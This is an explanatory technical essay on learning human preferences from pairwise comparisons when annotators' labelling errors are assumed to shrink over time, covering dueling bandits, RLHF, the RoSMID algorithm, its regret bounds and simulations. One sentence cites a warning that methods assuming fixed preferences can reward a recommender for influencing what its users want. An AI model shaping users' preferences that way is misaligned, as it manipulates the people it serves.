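# Learning human preferences when labelling errors are assumed to shrink over time

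## Learning from comparisons and the assumption that errors decay

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called the annotator, looks at two options and says which is better. Each answer is a label, and a program fits a model of the person's preferences to many labels.

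Annotators get some comparisons wrong. The standard methods treat these errors the same way from the first label to the last. Some newer methods assume instead that the errors shrink towards zero as annotators gain experience, so later labels deserve more trust. The assumption is appealing because people improve at most things they practise. But a mathematical guarantee requires more than general improvement. It also requires a rate of improvement and a level that the improvement eventually reaches.

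### Where the labels come from

Personalised recommendation is a common use of pairwise labels. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, gives the example of someone who readily says they prefer one film to another but struggles to score either. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* adds the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, which have no natural scale. A recommender can avoid the need for a scale by showing two films and recording which one the viewer picks.

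Developers also use comparisons to fine-tune language models, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. In one of their examples, from a public dataset of such comparisons called PRISM, the user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the answer with the warning.

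A viewer who picks a film then watches it and finds out whether the choice was good. Someone who labels answers for a language model judges on behalf of other people, usually as one of many annotators, and may never learn whether the preferred answer was right. Outsiders also have little information for checking how such labelling goes. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had, as of 2026, come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

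### Utility, the link function and regret

The utility of an option is a number for how good it is by the person's own preferences, and the utility gap is the difference between two options' utilities. Nobody observes utilities directly, and the program receives only the person's choice. A rule called the link function, written σ, turns the utility gap into the probability of that choice. The most common link is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool of statistics since 1952. Under this model, each option is chosen half the time when the gap is zero. The better option is chosen 62.2% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88.1% of the time when it is 2.

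The formula depends only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore reveal how far apart two options are, but Liu and colleagues point out that they can't reveal where the options sit on an absolute scale.

When an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options to show a person and sees only which one they prefer, the problem is called a dueling bandit. ("Bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, and the original problem was about a gambler choosing among several.) *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced the idea as a way for search engines to learn from their users' behaviour. The algorithm must try enough new options to find any that are better than those that have done well so far, but not so many that it wastes the user's time.

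Regret is the loss from offering options worse than the best one, summed over all rounds. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the best-developed treatment of decaying errors, measures this loss in winning probabilities. For each round, it adds the probabilities that the best option would beat each of the two options on offer, then subtracts 1. If both options lie 0.5 below the best, a logistic link gives a loss of 2 × 0.6225 − 1 = 0.245. If the best option is offered against itself, the loss is zero. An algorithm that keeps offering the worse pair has a regret of about 2,450 after 10,000 rounds. A successful algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round approaches zero.

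Regret is a better measure for a recommender than for fine-tuning a language model, where showing a paid annotator a bad answer does little damage and the final model is what counts. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) treats the goal of a good final result separately as "pure exploration", in which the algorithm has to identify the best option reliably in as few comparisons as possible. Labelling errors can make it harder both to keep regret low and to identify the best option.

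The basic model in the survey also assumes that each pair of options has a fixed winning probability and that the outcome of a comparison does not depend on earlier rounds. These assumptions do not hold for an annotator who learns while labelling.

### Noise that averages out and corruption that does not

Suppose a viewer really prefers film A to film B, by a gap of 0.5. She picks A in 62.2% of comparisons and B in 37.8%. Those picks of B are choice noise, the randomness that the link function already describes. This noise averages out over many comparisons. The chance that she picks B more often than A is about 13% over ten comparisons, but less than 1% over a hundred.

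Corruption is a shift in the gap that the viewer perceives. For example, she may undervalue A because she has never seen a film of its kind. If the shift is −0.1, she perceives a gap of 0.4 and picks A 59.9% of the time. The majority still favours A, and a program that ignores the corruption only underestimates how much she likes it. If the shift is −1, she perceives a gap of −0.5 and picks A only 37.8% of the time. After a hundred labels, the majority favours B about 99% of the time, and a program that treats every deviation as choice noise grows more confident in the wrong film as labels accumulate. Corruption reverses the answer when it works against the true gap and is larger than it.

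A true gap of 0.5 with a corruption of −1 produces the same label probabilities as a true gap of −0.5 with no corruption, so no number of labels collected on that pair under those conditions can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires a further assumption. One candidate is that errors decay, which implies that labels of the same pair collected much later will be closer to the truth.

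There are good reasons to expect systematic errors. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that random noise is the wrong model for a user who is still finding out what she likes, because her errors depend on what she has already tried. They describe a vicious circle in which a user who underrates a kind of film turns it down, gains no experience of it, and so goes on underrating it. Each refusal also trains the recommender to stop offering it.

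In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings of language-model output and found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators' errors had cancelled out, removing them would have left most of the averages roughly unchanged.

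### The assumption stated exactly

Cheng and colleagues write the probability that an annotator picks option a over option a′ at round t as σ(μ(a) − μ(a′) + c_t). Here μ stands for utility and c_t for the corruption at that round. They call the feedback "ρ-imperfect", for some ρ between 0 and 1, if there is a constant C such that

|c_t| ≤ C·t^(ρ−1) for every round t from 1 to T.

The constant C is the cap on corruption at round 1, in the same units as utility. The exponent ρ sets how fast the cap falls in later rounds. Cheng and colleagues call ρ the imperfection rate, though "decay exponent" is a plainer name. The cap falls faster when ρ is smaller and stays constant when ρ = 1.

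If C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the cap is 1/√t, which is 1 at round 1, 0.1 at round 100 and 0.01 at round 10,000. Under the worst corruption the cap allows, the viewer with the true gap of 0.5 would pick film A 37.8% of the time at round 1, 59.9% at round 100 and 62.0% at round 10,000. The following table repeats the calculation for other exponents, with C still equal to 1. Its last two columns show how long corruption can keep cancelling a real difference between two options.

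| ρ | Cap at round 100 | Cap at round 10,000 | Total of the caps over 10,000 rounds | Last round at which corruption can cancel a gap of 0.5 | Same, for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 37 | 2 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1,333 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 4,423 | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | no last round | no last round |

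How long a small gap remains at risk of reversal depends heavily on the exponent ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the gap is safe after a few hundred rounds. At ρ = 0.9, the errors still decay to zero, but the gap stays at risk for longer than any labelling project will run.

The total in the fourth column matters because it limits how much damage corruption can do overall. The sum of t^(ρ−1) over T rounds is at most the area under the same curve between 0 and T, which is T^ρ/ρ. Total corruption is therefore at most C·T^ρ/ρ. For C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 200, just above the actual total of 198.5. Cheng and colleagues give the total as C·T^ρ, leaving out the factor 1/ρ. In the example that would be 100, about half the actual total. When ρ is above zero, the omission doesn't change how the total grows with T, which is what their theorems are about, but it would mislead anyone who put numbers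 into the formula. When ρ = 0, the total grows with the logarithm of T rather than staying at C. With C = 1, it reaches about 9.8 after 10,000 rounds.

The cap applies to every round and every pair, so an annotator whose average error falls can still violate the definition with a brief lapse at round 9,000, unless C is large enough to cover it. Beneath the cap, the corruption is unrestricted. It may rise and fall, depend on which two options are shown and on everything the annotator has chosen before, and push in the most damaging direction every time. Cheng and colleagues describe their model as a restricted form of adversarial corruption. They restrict it because treating an ordinary person as a full adversary seems too pessimistic and could make algorithms needlessly cautious.

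Choice noise does not have to shrink. At round 10,000, the viewer in the example still picks the worse film about 38% of the time, but under the assumption these errors will have almost no systematic bias.

Cheng and colleagues cite four works for the claim that imperfection falls with interaction. Two study how people divide their choices between exploring new options and sticking with known ones. The other two, one of them by Yao and colleagues, are mathematical models that assume the user learns. Evidence on whether annotators' labelling errors shrink over time has to come from other work.

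### Three assumptions that resemble it

A constant error rate is the simplest alternative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half, for every pair and in every round. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.) If the better option would win with probability p, it appears to win with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With p = 62.2% and ε = 0.2, that is 57.3%. Random flips pull every probability towards 50% by the same proportion, but never past it. A program with the right value of ε can undo the shrinkage exactly, on average. In the bound the paper proves, the flips still multiply the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε), about 1.7 here, and making up for that takes nearly three times as many labels.

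Random errors can be fairly harmless even if they never fade, whereas a systematic error can reverse answers until it does. Measuring only the overall rate of wrong labels misses this difference. A constant flip rate also differs from ρ = 1, which lets a systematic error of size C persist for ever.

The literature on adversarial feedback instead assumes that total corruption stays within a fixed budget. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), an adversary sees both the pair on offer and the annotator's true answer, then decides whether to flip the label. It can flip at most C labels, in whichever rounds it chooses. Oh's *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) uses the same kind of budget for the related problem where the learner sees a numerical reward, capping corruption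 at 1 in each round and at C in total. As the paper explains, an adversary would exploit its freedom over timing by leaving most rounds uncorrupted and acting only when the algorithm tries an option it rarely tries, since a single observation then carries a large weight.

A decaying cap prevents an adversary from saving its corruption for the last rounds. An adversary limited only to a total of 198 over 10,000 rounds, and to 1 per round, can corrupt each of the last 198 rounds at full strength. Under the decaying cap with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is about the same, but the corruption in those last 198 rounds adds up to no more than 2. The units also differ, since a flip replaces one answer with its opposite, whereas a small corruption of utility only slightly changes a probability. With a logistic link, a corruption of 0.1 changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues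 nevertheless prove a lower bound on regret that gives reason to doubt that decaying errors make the problem much easier.

A final related assumption is that the preferences themselves change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lets the utility of an answer depend on the date, because new information or social trends may change what people want. According to the paper, a method that ignores this change wrongly treats it as label noise. The paper's method gives older labels exponentially less weight. If each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99, a label from a hundred steps ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one.

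Decaying errors and changing tastes are both reasons to trust recent labels more, and the two can look identical in the data. If a viewer picks film A 38% of the time in January and 60% in June, she may have misjudged it in January while her taste stayed the same, or her taste may have changed, in which case the January labels were right when she gave them. The program can eventually stop discounting labels by age if errors fade, but not if tastes keep drifting. The recommender itself may also have gradually changed her taste, which would look the same in her labels as decaying errors. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that methods which assume static preferences can end up rewarding a system for influencing what its users want, in ways they may not wish for.

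### Five premises behind the assumption

The informal argument for decay starts from the idea that practice helps and concludes that c_t is bounded. It depends on several intermediate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Practice makes an annotator's answers less erratic.
2. Steadier answers are closer to the annotator's true preference.
3. The error keeps falling towards zero, at a known rate.
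4. The algorithm's clock tracks the annotators' experience, on comparisons that get no harder.
5. A fixed preference exists for the answers to approach.

The definition does not require answers to become less erratic, because it places no condition on choice noise. Consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, and it enters the argument because an observer can measure it without knowing the true preference. Accuracy is how often the answer matches the true preference. A scale parameter, λ, describes how strongly choices follow the perceived gap in the formula for the probability of a choice, σ(λ × perceived gap). With a perceived gap of 0.5, raising λ from 1 to 4 increases the share of choices that go to the better option from 62.2% to 88.1%, and consistency from 53% to 79%.

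Whether greater consistency brings anyone closer to the truth depends on the corruption. The earlier viewer with a corruption of −1 perceives a gap of −0.5. Her consistency is 53%, the same as that of a viewer with no corruption, but her accuracy is 37.8% rather than 62.2%. If practice then raises her λ to 4 without correcting her misperception, her consistency rises to 79% and her accuracy falls to 11.9%. Evidence that people grow more consistent therefore supports decay only when other evidence shows that their perceived gaps are correct or becoming correct.

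Even if annotators do improve, the bound requires that they never stop improving. If an annotator's corruption levels off at 0.05, a cap with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5 holds until round 400 and fails from then on. Raising C to 10 only postpones the failure to round 40,000. If the error has any floor above zero, no exponent below 1 works for an unlimited number of rounds. The assumption that the rate is known also matters, because the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues propose uses ρ to set its learning rate. If a designer guesses too low, the algorithm gives its labels too much weight.

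Using t also involves an assumption about people, because t counts the algorithm's rounds and matches an annotator's experience only if one person supplies every label. If 1,000 annotators provide ten labels each, the cap with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5 is 0.01 at the 10,000th label. But each annotator has made only ten comparisons, and if t counted only that annotator's comparisons, the same formula would allow a corruption of 0.32 at the tenth.

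Even for a single person, experience of one thing may not carry over to another. In the model of Yao and colleagues, which uses an earlier, related assumption, a user's estimate for an item improves only after she has tried similar items. If her experience spreads evenly over all kinds of item, their condition implies an error that shrinks roughly as t^(γ−1/2), where γ, between 0 and 1/2, measures how slowly she learns. This is the decay assumption with ρ = γ + 1/2. For a kind of item she has never tried, the bound on her error never shrinks. Errors also depend on how difficult the comparison is. An algorithm that works well narrows its offers to options that are nearly equally good, and at round 10,000 a permitted corruption of 0.01 is enough to reverse a gap of 0.005.

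Finally, c_t measures distance from the true utility gap, so it assumes that such a gap exists, which practitioners have reason to question. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists drift during labelling among the known defects of preference data, along with answers that depend on framing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no preference about the pair in front of them and answer because the task requires an answer. For such a pair, c_t has no meaning. They name three conditions under which the usual reading of labels is a fair approximation: annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable across time and context, and the interface does not distort the answer. In their view, comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support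 often may not.

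## What decaying errors make possible for a learning algorithm

If all five premises hold, one person's errors stay under the cap C·t^(ρ−1) and the designer knows ρ. Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the larger of √T and T^ρ, where T is the number of rounds. Their algorithm, RoSMID, achieves this rate apart from a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 0.6 and 100,000 rounds, √T is about 316 and T^ρ is 1,000, so the corruption term, T^ρ, determines the rate.

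The options in these theorems are points in a continuous space with d dimensions, as in a recommender that describes every film by d numbers. Utility over that space is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as some parabola. An option only slightly worse than the best one must therefore lie close to it. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption of strong concavity by citing diminishing returns and common practice in economics. It is still a strong assumption about taste, because the utility of someone who loves horror films and musicals but hates everything in between has two peaks.

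### A lower bound from a small, steady bias

The full lower bound is Ω(d·max{√T, T^ρ}), where Ω means "at least a constant times". For any algorithm, even one given the value of ρ, some combination of utility, link function and permitted errors produces this much regret.

The core of the proof is a lemma about an easier problem, in which the learner sees a noisy utility score for each option instead of a comparison. The utility is μ(a) = θ·a − ½‖a‖², which peaks at a = θ, so finding the best option means finding θ. Each coordinate of θ is β or −β, chosen by a coin toss. The sign of coordinate i affects the score only through the term θᵢaᵢ. The adversary cancels that term by adding a corruption of −θᵢaᵢ, so the scores look the same whichever sign is correct.

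A one-dimensional example shows how large the loss is. Take C = 1, ρ = 0.6 and T = 100,000. The proof sets β = √C·T^((ρ−1)/2), which is 0.1 here, and restricts the options to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The best option is 0.1 if θ is 0.1 and −0.1 if θ is −0.1, with a utility of 0.005 in either case. After the corruption, every option a appears to have a utility of −a²/2 in both cases, so the learner can do no better than offer 0 every time. This loses 0.005 per round, for a total of C·T^ρ/2 = 500.

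The corruption in this example never exceeds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which equals C·T^(ρ−1), the cap in the last round. The cap in the first round is 1, so the adversary uses at most a hundredth of what the definition allows in that round. Cheng and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the general construction also stays within the last round's cap, since the bias in every round is at most β² = C·T^(ρ−1).

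The lower bound therefore doesn't depend on the large early errors that motivated the assumption. It comes entirely from a bias of 0.01 that lasts for the whole project. An annotator with this bias doesn't improve between the first label and the last, but still satisfies the definition with ρ = 0.6. Each wrong choice also loses little, because the best and worst options in the example differ in utility by only 0.02. A designer who wants a good film, but not necessarily the best one, could ignore this loss.

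Cheng and colleagues extend the lemma from scores to comparisons by treating the two options in each round as separate streams. If a dueling algorithm had less than twice the regret that the lemma requires, at least one stream would have regret below the lemma's bound, which is impossible. A linear link function then converts utilities into winning probabilities. The adversary can also apply the same trick to comparisons directly. If it shifts the gap between a and a′ by −θ(a − a′), the perceived gap is (a′² − a²)/2, which does not depend on θ. This takes at most twice as much corruption and works for any link function.

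### Linear utility, and a doubt about the number of dimensions

Proposition 1 in the paper gives a lower bound with the same rate for linear utility, μ(a) = θ·a, which has no curved peak. In one dimension, with options from −1 to 1, the proof sets β to C·T^(ρ−1), or 0.01 in the running example. The adversary again cancels θa, so the learner cannot tell whether θ is positive or negative and loses an average of 0.01 per round, or 1,000 in total.

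Yao and colleagues built an algorithm for a user with linear utility who is still learning her own tastes, and proved an upper bound on its regret. They left open whether a better algorithm could exist. Proposition 1 settles the question by showing that their bound already grows as slowly as possible in T.

The factor d in these lower bounds is less certain than the growth in T. The proofs treat the coordinates one at a time, each with an adversary that cancels only that coordinate. A single adversary hiding all d signs at once may need d times as much corruption, which would exceed the cap. If β is reduced until the corruption fits, the guaranteed loss for the curved utility drops to about C·T^ρ/2, without the factor d.

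A result for linear utility supports the same conclusion. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* lists an existing algorithm for noisy linear scores whose regret grows as d√T + √d·C∞, up to logarithmic factors. C∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption the adversary prepared for any option. Under the decaying cap, C∞ is at most C·T^ρ/ρ, so the corruption term grows no faster than √d·T^ρ. For large d, this is below the lower bound in Proposition 1, but the rate in T still holds when d is fixed.

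### Why one half is the dividing line

The √T in the lower bound comes from random noise and would be there even without corruption. Cheng and colleagues take it from a 2013 theorem by Ohad Shamir about learning from noisy scores, and the one-dimensional example shows why it arises. Without corruption, the scores under θ = β and θ = −β differ by at most 2β² per round. Over T rounds, random noise can hide a difference of roughly 1/√T per round, which is 0.0032 for 100,000 rounds. Options further out would make the difference easier to detect, but the loss from them grows as fast as the information they provide.

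Noise can therefore make a β² of about T^(−1/2) undetectable, and corruption can do the same for a β² of C·T^(ρ−1). The corruption term is larger only if ρ is above one half. With C = 1 and T = 100,000, the noise term is about 0.0032. At ρ = 0.25, the cap on corruption in the last round is 0.00018, so the error from noise is much larger than the bias from corruption. At ρ = 0.6, the cap is 0.01, and the bias is larger than the noise.

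The threshold describes long-run growth, however, and a large C can delay the point at which noise outweighs corruption. With ρ = 0.4 and C = 10, corruption contributes about 1,000 after 100,000 rounds, while noise contributes 316. The two terms become equal only after ten billion rounds.

### How RoSMID works

RoSMID (Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling) adapts an algorithm that Wataru Kumagai published in 2017 for comparisons without corruption. RoSMID keeps a current option, compares it with a nearby one, and uses the answer to work out which direction leads to better options.

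1. Before the first round, the designer picks a barrier function R, which is low in the middle of the set of options and rises to infinity at its edge. The algorithm starts at the option where R is lowest.
2. In each round, the algorithm adds to R a penalty on the distance from every option it has used so far. The resulting function, R_t, curves more and more sharply as the rounds go by.
3. It picks a direction u_t at random.
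4. It shows the person the current option, a_t, and a trial option a short way off in that direction. The distance shrinks as R_t becomes more sharply curved.
5. It turns the answer into an estimate of the slope: the answer, times d, times the square root of the curvature of R_t, times u_t. The answer counts as 1 if the current option wins and 0 if the trial option wins.
6. It moves against that estimate, by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. The barrier shortens any step that would come close to the edge.

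The algorithm thus backs away from a trial option that lost and stays put after one that won. Over many random directions, it backs away most often from the downhill ones, and so it drifts uphill. (Anyone who implements it should check the sign. By the paper's own definition, the feedback term in the printed pseudocode equals 1 when the trial option wins, which would send the algorithm downhill. The proof uses the version described here.)

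The only change from Kumagai's algorithm is the learning rate, η = √(log T)/(d·T^max{0.5, ρ}). With d = 5 and T = 100,000, the rate is 0.0021 for any ρ up to 0.5, 0.00068 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.00002 for ρ = 0.9. The designer has to know T and ρ in advance, but not C, although the regret bound in the proof grows with the square of C once C is large.

A lower learning rate helps because each misleading answer moves the current option less, and because the penalty in step 2 builds up more slowly, which keeps the trial options further from the current one. Near the end of a run, the distance between the current and trial options is roughly T^((ρ−1)/2), ignoring constants, which is 0.1 in the running example. A corruption of 0.01 can reverse a comparison over that distance only where the slope of the utility is below 0.1. If the utility function curves like the parabola in the lower bound, this happens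 within 0.1 of the peak, where the current option is at most 0.005 worse than the best. Over 100,000 rounds, that adds up to 500, the same loss as in the lower bound. This rough calculation explains why the two theorems give the same rate, though it is not the proof.

### The four steps of the proof

The first step of the proof is to calculate how much corruption biases the estimated slope. The bias is proportional to d, to the change in the winning probability, and to the square root of the curvature of R_t. This curvature grows as the options get closer together, so the same corruption biases the estimate more when the two options are similar.

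Next, the proof splits regret into two parts:

Regret ≤ C₀·log T/η + 8d²ηT + a constant + 2 × feedback error.

The terms before the feedback error account for the regret that occurs even without corruption. A low learning rate η makes the first term large because the algorithm approaches the peak slowly, and a high η makes the second large because the algorithm overreacts to noise. Without corruption, setting η to about 1/(d√T) balances the two terms and gives regret of about d√T.

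The third step bounds the feedback error. Its main term is the sum over all rounds t of √t times the corruption times the square root of the current option's shortfall from the best. The shortfall appears because, under strong concavity, an option with a small shortfall must be close to the peak, where a step in the wrong direction does little harm.

These three steps work for corruption with any timing. Only the fourth needs the cap to fall from round to round. The shortfall is itself what the proof is trying to bound, so Cheng and colleagues start from a crude bound on regret, use it to limit the average shortfall, and put that limit back into the formula to get a better bound. Each pass halves the distance between the exponent and ρ. For ρ = 0.6, the exponents are 1.05, which is worse than no bound, then 0.825, 0.7125, 0.656 and so on towards 0.6.

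The repetition works because a falling cap spreads the corruption thinly over the rounds, so a small average shortfall means little harm. If an adversary were limited only in the total amount of corruption, it could concentrate all of it in the rounds with the largest shortfalls, and a small average shortfall would not limit the harm.

### What knowing the decay is worth

Proposition 2 covers the same algorithm without the falling cap. The total corruption is still of order T^ρ, but it can come at any time, and the learning rate is proportional to T^(−α) for some α between ½ and 1. The regret is then at most of order

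d·T^α + √d·T^((1−α)/2+ρ) + d·T^ρ.

A designer who knows the size of the total can set α to (1 + 2ρ)/3, which balances the first two terms. Otherwise, the designer can use the default, α = ½, which is best when there is no corruption. The table below gives the guarantees for 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions.

| ρ | Errors decay, ρ known | Any timing, total known | Any timing, total unknown (α = ½) |
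|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 316 | 316 | 316 |
| 0.4 | 316 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 2,200 | 5,600 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 4,600 | 17,800 |
| 0.75 | 5,600 | 14,700 | none |
| 0.9 | 31,600 | 46,400 | none |

If total corruption is at most about T^0.25, knowing that corruption decays gains nothing, because the default already does as well as it would without corruption. The advantage of knowing this over knowing only the total is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is almost sevenfold, and shrinks again for slower decay. Above ρ = 0.5, knowing the total may be more valuable than knowing that corruption decays. At ρ = 0.75, the default has no guarantee, while a designer who knows only the total still has one.

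The table compares what Cheng and colleagues could prove, which may not reflect how hard the problems are. A better proof or algorithm could lower the numbers for arbitrary timing. The constants are also very large. The proof bounds regret by 144·d·K·√(log T)·T^ρ, where K depends on the problem and is at least 8 by definition. With d = 5, ρ = 0.6 and 100,000 rounds, this bound is at least 19 million, although regret cannot exceed 1 per round, or 100,000 in total. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 150 billion rounds. The theorem helps show how regret grows, but it can't be used to forecast regret in a project with human annotators.

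### The price of robustness

Lowering the learning rate to protect against corruption can increase regret when there is none. Proposition 2 also shows that for some utility and link function, RoSMID with a given α has regret of at least order T^α even when no label is corrupted. A designer who prepares for decaying errors with ρ = 0.6 may therefore incur regret of about 1,000 on uncorrupted labels, instead of 316. Preparing for ρ = 0.9 may raise the regret to about 31,600, a hundred times as much as necessary.

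The same trade-off holds for dueling bandit gradient descent (Proposition 3), the older algorithm of Yue and Joachims, which needs only a concave utility. Its regret is at most of order √d·(T^(1−α) + T^(α+ρ)), for α up to ¼. At α = ¼, it can tolerate total corruption of almost T^0.75, and its regret without corruption is about T^0.75, or 5,600 when T = 100,000. At α = 0.05, it can tolerate almost T^0.95, but its regret without corruption rises to about 56,000.

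Part of this trade-off is unavoidable for any algorithm that has no information about the total corruption. For example, one user might value only the first attribute of an item, while another values the first and second equally. An algorithm that serves the first user efficiently soon stops offering items with much of the second attribute. An adversary can then make the second user look like the first by hiding her enjoyment of that attribute whenever it comes up, which takes little corruption because it rarely comes up. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the second user loses 0.25 in every round. If the algorithm's regret without corruption is of order T^α, the deception takes a total corruption of only about T^((1+α)/2), or T^0.75 for the most efficient algorithms, which have α = ½.

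The attack needs even less corruption when utility is linear. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), earlier work showed that an adversary can force regret proportional to T with a total corruption of R/d, where R is the algorithm's regret on clean data. If R is d√T, that total is about √T, or 316 over 100,000 rounds.

These attacks assume an adversary who reacts to what the algorithm has just chosen. A person who misjudges certain films the same way every time is not reacting to those choices. For corruption that is fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices, the same 2026 paper describes a method called COBE, which can remove the need to know the total amount of corruption in advance. COBE runs several versions of an algorithm, each prepared for a different amount, and chooses among them. It requires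 suitable feedback and algorithms, and Cheng and colleagues do not extend it to comparisons in a continuous space.

### The simulations

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated users. The options filled a ball of radius 10 in five dimensions, the utility was the same parabola as in the lower bound, and the link was logistic. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds. For each value of ρ, from 0.5 to 1, they averaged five runs and estimated how fast regret grew by fitting a line to the last 1% of rounds on a logarithmic scale. For every ρ below 1, the slope was less than ρ, as the upper bound predicts.

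This support is weaker than it may seem because, over so short a stretch, the slope is essentially the loss per round at the end of the run divided by the average loss per round. It shows whether the algorithm is still improving, but it cannot establish a long-run growth rate. The paper also does not state the constant C or how the simulated errors depended on the options. Utility in this set-up ranges from −150 to 50, so a corruption of around 1 would hardly matter until the algorithm was close to the peak.

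In a second set of simulations, the algorithms were not given ρ. RoSMID with α = ½ did best. A heuristic called Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms play against each other, came close despite having no theoretical guarantee. The simulated errors still followed the decaying pattern, with ρ at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75, although Cheng and colleagues present this as a test with arbitrary corruption. The simulations therefore tested the case where the designer does not know the rate of decay, rather than one where an adversary times the corruption to do the most damage.

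Further runs showed a trade-off between robustness and regret. With α = 0.9, RoSMID tolerated errors at ρ = 0.95. With α = 0.8, its regret grew more slowly at ρ = 0.5 than with α = 0.9, but at ρ = 0.95 it grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Is arbitrary timing really harder?

Decaying corruption is a special case of arbitrary corruption, so the lower bound of T^ρ applies to both. When the total corruption is known but its timing is arbitrary, the best achievable rate must lie between T^ρ and the T^((1+2ρ)/3) of Proposition 2. At ρ = 0.6, that is between 1,000 and 4,600. If the true figure is 1,000, then decay makes the problem no easier, and a designer needs to know only the total. Cheng and colleagues left this question open for strongly concave utility, and it still appears to be open as of December 2026. Work from the past two years has answered it for several related problems.

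For linear utility, the timing of the errors does not change how regret grows with T. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* proves a regret bound of order d√T + dC for noisy scores, where C is now the total corruption. For a continuous set of options, the method is impractical because it must approximate the set with a list whose length grows exponentially with d. For comparisons with linear utility, Oh proves a lower bound that contains the same two terms.

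The timing of errors also does no harm when the learner sees slopes directly. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) proves regret proportional to √T + k, where k measures the total corruption of the slopes. A comparison gives only indirect evidence about a slope, because the algorithm has to divide the difference between two options by the distance between them. At a distance of 0.2, the division multiplies any corruption by five. Moving the options further apart reduces this effect but means offering worse options. Balancing these two effects as well as possible again gives T^((1+2ρ)/3), the rate in Proposition 2. A proof of a better rate would have to use the fact that wrong slopes matter less near the peak, and so far only the decaying cap has made that possible.

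Two papers each supply part of what an answer would need. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret of about √T from comparisons when the objective is smooth and strongly curved, even if it changes from round to round, but assumes that nobody corrupts the answers. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses* (Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto, 2026) allows arbitrary corruption totalling C, but its learner sees a score for each option instead of comparisons. Its regret bound for smooth objectives grows as T^(2/3) + √C·T^(2/3). With 100,000 rounds and a total corruption of 1,000, that is about 70,000, far above even the 4,600 of Proposition 2, though the objectives need not be strongly curved.

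## Why an annotator's errors might shrink, and where they might stop

All these theorems assume that the cap on labelling errors falls over time. None of the four works that Cheng and colleagues cite for this assumption tracked anyone's labelling errors over time, but they do suggest that errors could plausibly shrink because people learn what things are worth by trying them and seeing how they turn out. This reason applies well to someone choosing films but poorly to someone comparing chatbot answers. It also leaves open whether the errors ever reach zero.

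### What the cited studies measured

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007) reviews research on how people and animals choose between exploiting an option they know to be good and exploring others that may be better. In one experiment it describes, people chose among four slot machines whose payouts drifted slowly. The best fit of three models was one in which players choose randomly, with higher probabilities for the machines they currently value more, much as the link function assumes. The experiment studied how people choose, and because the payouts drifted, what the players had learned kept going out of date.

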